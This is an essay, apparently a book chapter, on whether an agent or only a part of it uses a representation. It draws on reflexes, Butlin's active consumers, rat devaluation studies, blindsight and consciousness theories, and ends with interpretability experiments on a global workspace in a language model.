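An experiment can show that some process inside a mouse or a network uses a state, but not that the mouse or the network as a whole uses it. Suppose a cook touches a hot pan. A circuit in her spinal cord pulls her arm back before the pain signal reaches her brain. The circuit responds to information about heat, and protects her hand only if that information is right, but we wouldn't say the cook used the information. She does use it a minute later, when she remembers which pan is hot and lifts the other one.

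The accounts of use discussed so far don't distinguish between an agent using a model and a part of the agent using it. Our definition only requires that some process uses a structure. For Millikan and Papineau, a consumer can be a whole monkey or a part of its brain.

### Readers inside readers

If we say that the cook uses information once it reaches the part of her that understands it, we face a regress. Philosophers call such a part a homunculus, or "little person". Suppose a rat finds its way because a reader in its brain consults a map there. If this reader has to understand the map as a hiker understands a paper one, it needs its own inner representation of the map and a second reader to understand that representation. The second reader needs a third, and so on.

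Dennett replied in *Brainstorms* (1978) that readers inside the head are harmless if each one is less capable than the system it helps to explain. We can replace a clever reader with a team of simpler ones, and each of those with a team of even simpler ones, until a machine could do each member's job.

The forager that stores 0.8 for the path to the northern clearing, for example, has to work out whether 80% is more than 70%. In binary, 80 is 1010000 and 70 is 1000110. A simple part can compare the two numbers digit by digit from the left and stop at the first difference. The first two digits match, but the third is 1 in 80 and 0 in 70, so 80 is larger. Each step only requires distinguishing a 1 from a 0, which a switch can do without understanding anything about paths.

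This stops the regress but leaves open where the agent is. None of the forager's switches is the forager, so if the forager uses the stored number, it must do so because of how its parts work together.

### Consumers that can act independently

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that representations typically have active consumers, systems that can act independently of them. One of his contrasting cases is the hormone vasopressin, which the brain releases when the blood becomes too concentrated. The kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. Calling vasopressin a message to the kidneys adds nothing to the chemical explanation of what they do, yet Millikan's theory seems to count it as a representation because it has a producer and a consumer.

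Some philosophers would not count vasopressin as a representation, because they hold that a representation must come from a process that can recognise the same thing from many different stimuli, as a bird can recognise a predator from different angles. Butlin thinks this excludes too much. When honeybees smell a familiar flower in the hive, they fly to the place where they remember that flower growing. They may detect the scent by a single chemical cue, but they use it in a sophisticated way. The scent guides them only in combination with a memory, and rewards can change how they respond to it.

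It is hard to say exactly what makes a consumer active. It isn't enough for a representation to be able to lead to more than one response. Silk trees fold their leaves at night when a chemical acts on cells at the base of the leaf. If the tree also made a second chemical that sometimes blocked the first, the first could have two results, but the leaf would be just as passive. It also isn't enough for something else to be able to cause the same response. The kidneys wouldn't become active if a second hormone had the same effect on them as vasopressin.

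Butlin therefore suggests looking for two mechanisms, one that registers the representation and one that generates the behaviour, neither of which is a component of the other. The kidneys fail this test because the parts that respond to vasopressin belong to the machinery that moves the water. Ants pass it when they rush towards the source of an alarm chemical, because the system that moves their legs also works when there is no alarm. We can explain how an ant runs without mentioning the chemical, and then use the chemical to explain why the ant runs when there is danger. Butlin offers the test, with reservations, as a sufficient but not necessary condition for representation.

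The test may distinguish a consumer from a mere link in a causal chain, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from one of its parts. An animal that plans its route passes, since it can walk for many other reasons. The cook's reflex also passes, because the spinal cells that register the pain signal are separate from the muscles and motor neurons that bend her arm, and she can also bend her arm at will. Even a thermostat can pass if a timer can also light the furnace, because the switch that responds to the metal strip is then separate from the mechanism that produces the heat.

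Butlin discusses a related difficulty with the human brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, can represent how rewarding an outcome would be. Other areas combine this with information about which actions lead to which outcomes. If the resulting behaviour is taken to be the calculation of which action is best, one mechanism may both register the reward and generate the result. There are two mechanisms if the behaviour is instead taken to be the action of the whole person. This second reading fits Butlin's test better, but it already assumes that the whole person is the one who acts.

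### Many readers or many goals

Another proposal is that an agent uses information when it is available to many of the agent's processes. The philosopher Ned Block introduced a similar notion in 1995, calling a state access-conscious if it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action, including speech. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, attributes this availability to a shared store that specialised processes throughout the brain can read. The cook's memory of the hot pan can guide her hand, her plans and what she tells a visitor, whereas the pain signal in her reflex circuit has only one effect.

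Whether the agent is the user can't depend only on how many of its parts respond to the information. Adrenaline carries the information that something alarming has happened, and the heart, lungs, liver and pupils all respond to it. But someone whose pupils widen isn't thereby using the information to decide anything.

We could instead ask whether the agent's goals control how it responds to the information. In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a test of this in rats. They trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets, with no lever present. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had been made ill pressed it less than the others did, even though pressing had never made them ill. They had apparently combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned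 about the pellets. Adams later found that rats given much more training kept pressing even when they no longer wanted the food.

The rats with less training seem to act as agents when they use their knowledge of the lever. In the others, the lever triggers a habit that no longer depends on what the animal wants. A reflex can come partly under an agent's control, as when the cook keeps hold of a hot dish because she would rather burn her fingers than drop dinner.

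On this view, the number of the agent's goals that a model can serve matters more than the number of processes that read it. A rat might have only one process that plans routes, but the rat itself uses its map if that process can search for food, water or a way out, depending on what the rat needs. To apply this test, we have to know which goals are the rat's own. We have several kinds of evidence for that, but if we define goals in terms of what an agent represents, we are back in Demski's circle.

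### What theories of consciousness mean by use

In some theories, using a model is part of being conscious. Consciousness here usually means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or feel pain. The theories differ about what counts as using a model, and therefore about what the user is.

The physicist Giulio Ruffini's 2017 algorithmic theory is the closest to our subject. It measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" 500,000 times. Ruffini hypothesises that structured experience arises when a system has and uses compressive models of this kind to track its inputs and interact with the world. Using a model here means running it. Ruffini takes the existence of consciousness as an axiom and tries to explain the structure of experience,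 not why experience exists.

The user in this theory is supposed to be a whole cognitive system, but a part of the brain can also run a model. Many neuroscientists think that the cerebellum predicts how movements will feel and uses those predictions to correct the movements. People with severe damage to the cerebellum move clumsily, but they don't stop having experiences. If the cerebellum does run such a model, the theory needs to explain why running it contributes so little to experience.

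In attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention to help control it. Attention is a complicated competition among signals, but the model leaves out the neurons and depicts something like an inner awareness that takes hold of things. According to the theory, when people say they are aware of an apple, they are reporting what this model contains. The model therefore has two uses, controlling attention and informing what people say about themselves. The direct user may be just the part of the brain that controls attention, even though the model depicts the whole person as aware.

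In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested the first of these uses in an artificial agent that had to catch a falling ball while seeing clearly only through a small movable window. The agent learned to catch the ball when it had a signal giving the window's position, but did much worse without one. This supports the claim that a model of attention is useful for controlling attention. On the separate question of whether such a model explains experience, Graziano's answer is that it explains why we are convinced we have experience.

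A 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues draws on several theories to list 14 properties that would be evidence of consciousness in an AI system. One is that the system models how its outputs affect its inputs, and uses this model in perception or control. Suppose a robot turns its camera 10 degrees to the left. If nothing else moves, the scene should shift 10 degrees to the right. If a ball shifts 12 degrees to the right, the robot can work out that the ball itself moved 2 degrees. The robot uses the model in perception when it separates changes like this from the effects of its own movement, and in control when it chooses a movement by its expected effect on what the camera will see.

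A device with only this property is easy to build. An ordinary thermostat affects its own input by warming the room, but has no model of this. A more elaborate one could learn that the room keeps warming by two degrees after the heater goes off, and switch the heater off two degrees early. Butlin, Long and colleagues treat the properties as indicators, so a system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness. They don't claim that such a thermostat would be conscious.

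### Using what one can't see

Blindsight tests whether use is enough for consciousness. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported that a patient known as DB could point quite accurately at lights in his blind area when they asked him to guess. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described TN, who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides. He walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, and was unaware of avoiding any obstacles.

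Some process in these patients uses visual information by our definition. Different object positions lead to different movements, and the movements succeed only if the information matches the world. The third condition, which concerns relations among states, also seems to hold at least slightly, because the patients can respond to objects in positions they haven't practised. If they are right that they see nothing, using visual information in this way isn't enough for visual experience.

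But the patients may not use the information as agents in the full sense. Block pointed out that a thirsty patient wouldn't spontaneously reach for a glass of water in the blind area. The patients usually have to be prompted to guess. In 2008 Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey asked another patient, GY, to name the location where a target had *not* appeared. He could do this in his normal field, but in his blind field he tended to name the place where it had appeared. Someone with no information would have followed the instruction half the time by luck. GY did worse, so information was affecting his answers, but he couldn't use it to follow the instruction.

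Betting gave a similar result. In a 2007 experiment by Persaud, Peter McLeod and Cowey, GY guessed correctly about 70% of the time, but bet high on only about half of his correct guesses. He would have won more by always betting high. Critics replied that low bets may show caution, not a lack of awareness. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is a degraded form of conscious vision, which patients are reluctant to call seeing. Some patients report a feeling that something moved.

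Blindsight is evidence against the view that visual information becomes conscious whenever any process uses it, provided the patients' reports are accurate. It doesn't refute the view that consciousness requires use by the whole agent, because the patients also seem to lack some of this whole-agent use.

### From capability to consciousness

The theorems discussed earlier suggest a more ambitious argument. If capable agents must have world-models, and the right kind of world-model brings consciousness, then building capable enough agents would produce conscious ones. Nayebi makes no claim about consciousness in the paper, and writes in its discussion that theories of consciousness need more evidence. But in writing about the paper elsewhere, Nayebi has argued that the conclusion is reasonable, while stressing that nobody has proved the step from capability to consciousness.

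The argument starts with memory. Suppose fruit falls in a clearing 80% of the time on the morning after rain, and 20% of the time after a dry day. The clearing looks the same either way, rain is as common as dry weather, and the forager has to bet on whether fruit will fall. A forager that forgets yesterday's weather wins half its bets on average, whatever it does. The best possible forager wins 80%. The forgetful one therefore falls short by

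1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%

A forager that falls short by less than this must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases. This is a simple case of Nayebi's result about memory, mentioned earlier. This step is the strongest in the argument, because the memory affects the bets, and the bets succeed only if the memory matches the weather.

An agent has to model itself, as well as the world, only as far as its tasks require, because the theorems cover only distinctions that its goals depend on. The argument that an agent must model itself to predict the results of its actions is therefore true only in a weak sense. The forager can store that taking the path gives it an 80% chance of reaching the northern clearing, without representing its own body, beliefs or attention. If it sometimes had a lame leg, and its success depended on allowing for this, it would need to keep track of the leg.

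The argument also draws on something like emotion. If the best response to the same situation changes between regimes, such as seasons of scarce and plentiful food, a successful agent's memory must keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares such a memory to the moods and bodily drives that affect much of what an animal does. He describes this as a claim about organisation, not about feelings, and a heating system with a winter setting also keeps track of a regime.

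Finally, agents that succeed at the same tasks may develop similar internal states. Nayebi proves that if two agents' errors shrink towards zero on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, then their memory states differ only in their labels. This suggests that robots that become good at human tasks will have states that match ours, though nobody has shown that human memory keeps only what some set of tests requires. Even if it does, robots and humans could use the matching states in different processes. For example, someone might guess the location of a light equally well in the blind and sighted parts of their visual field, yet report seeing it only in the sighted part.

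GY's bets also show why the choice of tests matters. Nayebi proves that we can't in general tell how likely an agent takes two outcomes to be from its bets on which is more likely. To find out, we would have to let it choose between the bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning. An agent could therefore do perfectly on the simple bets without having anything like a degree of confidence that it could use when the stakes changed.

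The last step in the argument is from this structure to experience. One objection is that whether an agent has experience may depend on how its world-model, memory and other parts are connected. The reply is that people are conscious even though no two human brains are wired the same way. But human brains share much of their large-scale organisation, so the differences among them are little evidence about systems organised very differently.

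### A workspace in a language model

Recent work on a language model lets us compare several uses of the same information. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these states to the brain activity that we can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

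A language model processes text in a series of layers and chooses the next word from the activity in the last one. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activity in layer ℓ, and h_final is the activity in the last layer at the same point in the text or later. J_ℓ estimates how a small change in h_ℓ affects h_final. Averaging over 1,000 texts shows a pattern's general tendency to make the model say a certain word, rather than its effect in one context. The J-space is the set of states made up of a few such patterns.

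When researchers prompted the model to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer. After they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered that it had thought of rugby. The J-space accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the variance in the activity that represented a typical concept. Yet swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

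Other experiments separated reporting information from using it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, highlight one in which the model read a passage in Spanish. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French and gave the old currency as the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model could continue a sentence with an adjective, as the grammar required, without the label "adjective" appearing in the J-space. The label appeared when they asked which part of speech would come next.

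The researchers also ran a test similar to GY's. They gave the model a passage that hinted at France and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often. As with GY, information could still guide the obvious response without being available for the opposite one.

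The comparison with blindsight has limits. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and their method began by searching for states that affect what the model says. Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Long, commenting on the work, point out that this search method could partly explain why the states have such wide effects. They think the evidence strongly supports the existence of a privileged set of representations, but does not yet establish that these form a unified stream or a workspace that connects specialised modules. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neural version of workspace theory, also comment on the work and see many parallels with the human brain. But they note that the model lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity, a body, and a lasting memory of events.

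It is also unclear who the agent is. Butlin and the other commentators quote the philosopher Neil Levy, who suggests that access consciousness matters because it makes information available to systems "constitutive of the agent". We can usually identify a rat by its body, but in a language model the agent might be the network, a single conversation, or the Assistant, the character the network plays when it answers users. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space reflected the Assistant's point of view only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that, according to the commentators, it seemed to reflect different points of view at different times.

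Which information we should say the agent uses depends on what we take the agent to be. If the agent is a network whose goal is to predict text, continuing the passage in Spanish serves that goal, and the network doesn't need the J-space to do it. If the agent is an Assistant whose goal is to answer questions, the information it uses is in the J-space, and continuing the passage in Spanish is more like the cook's reflex.
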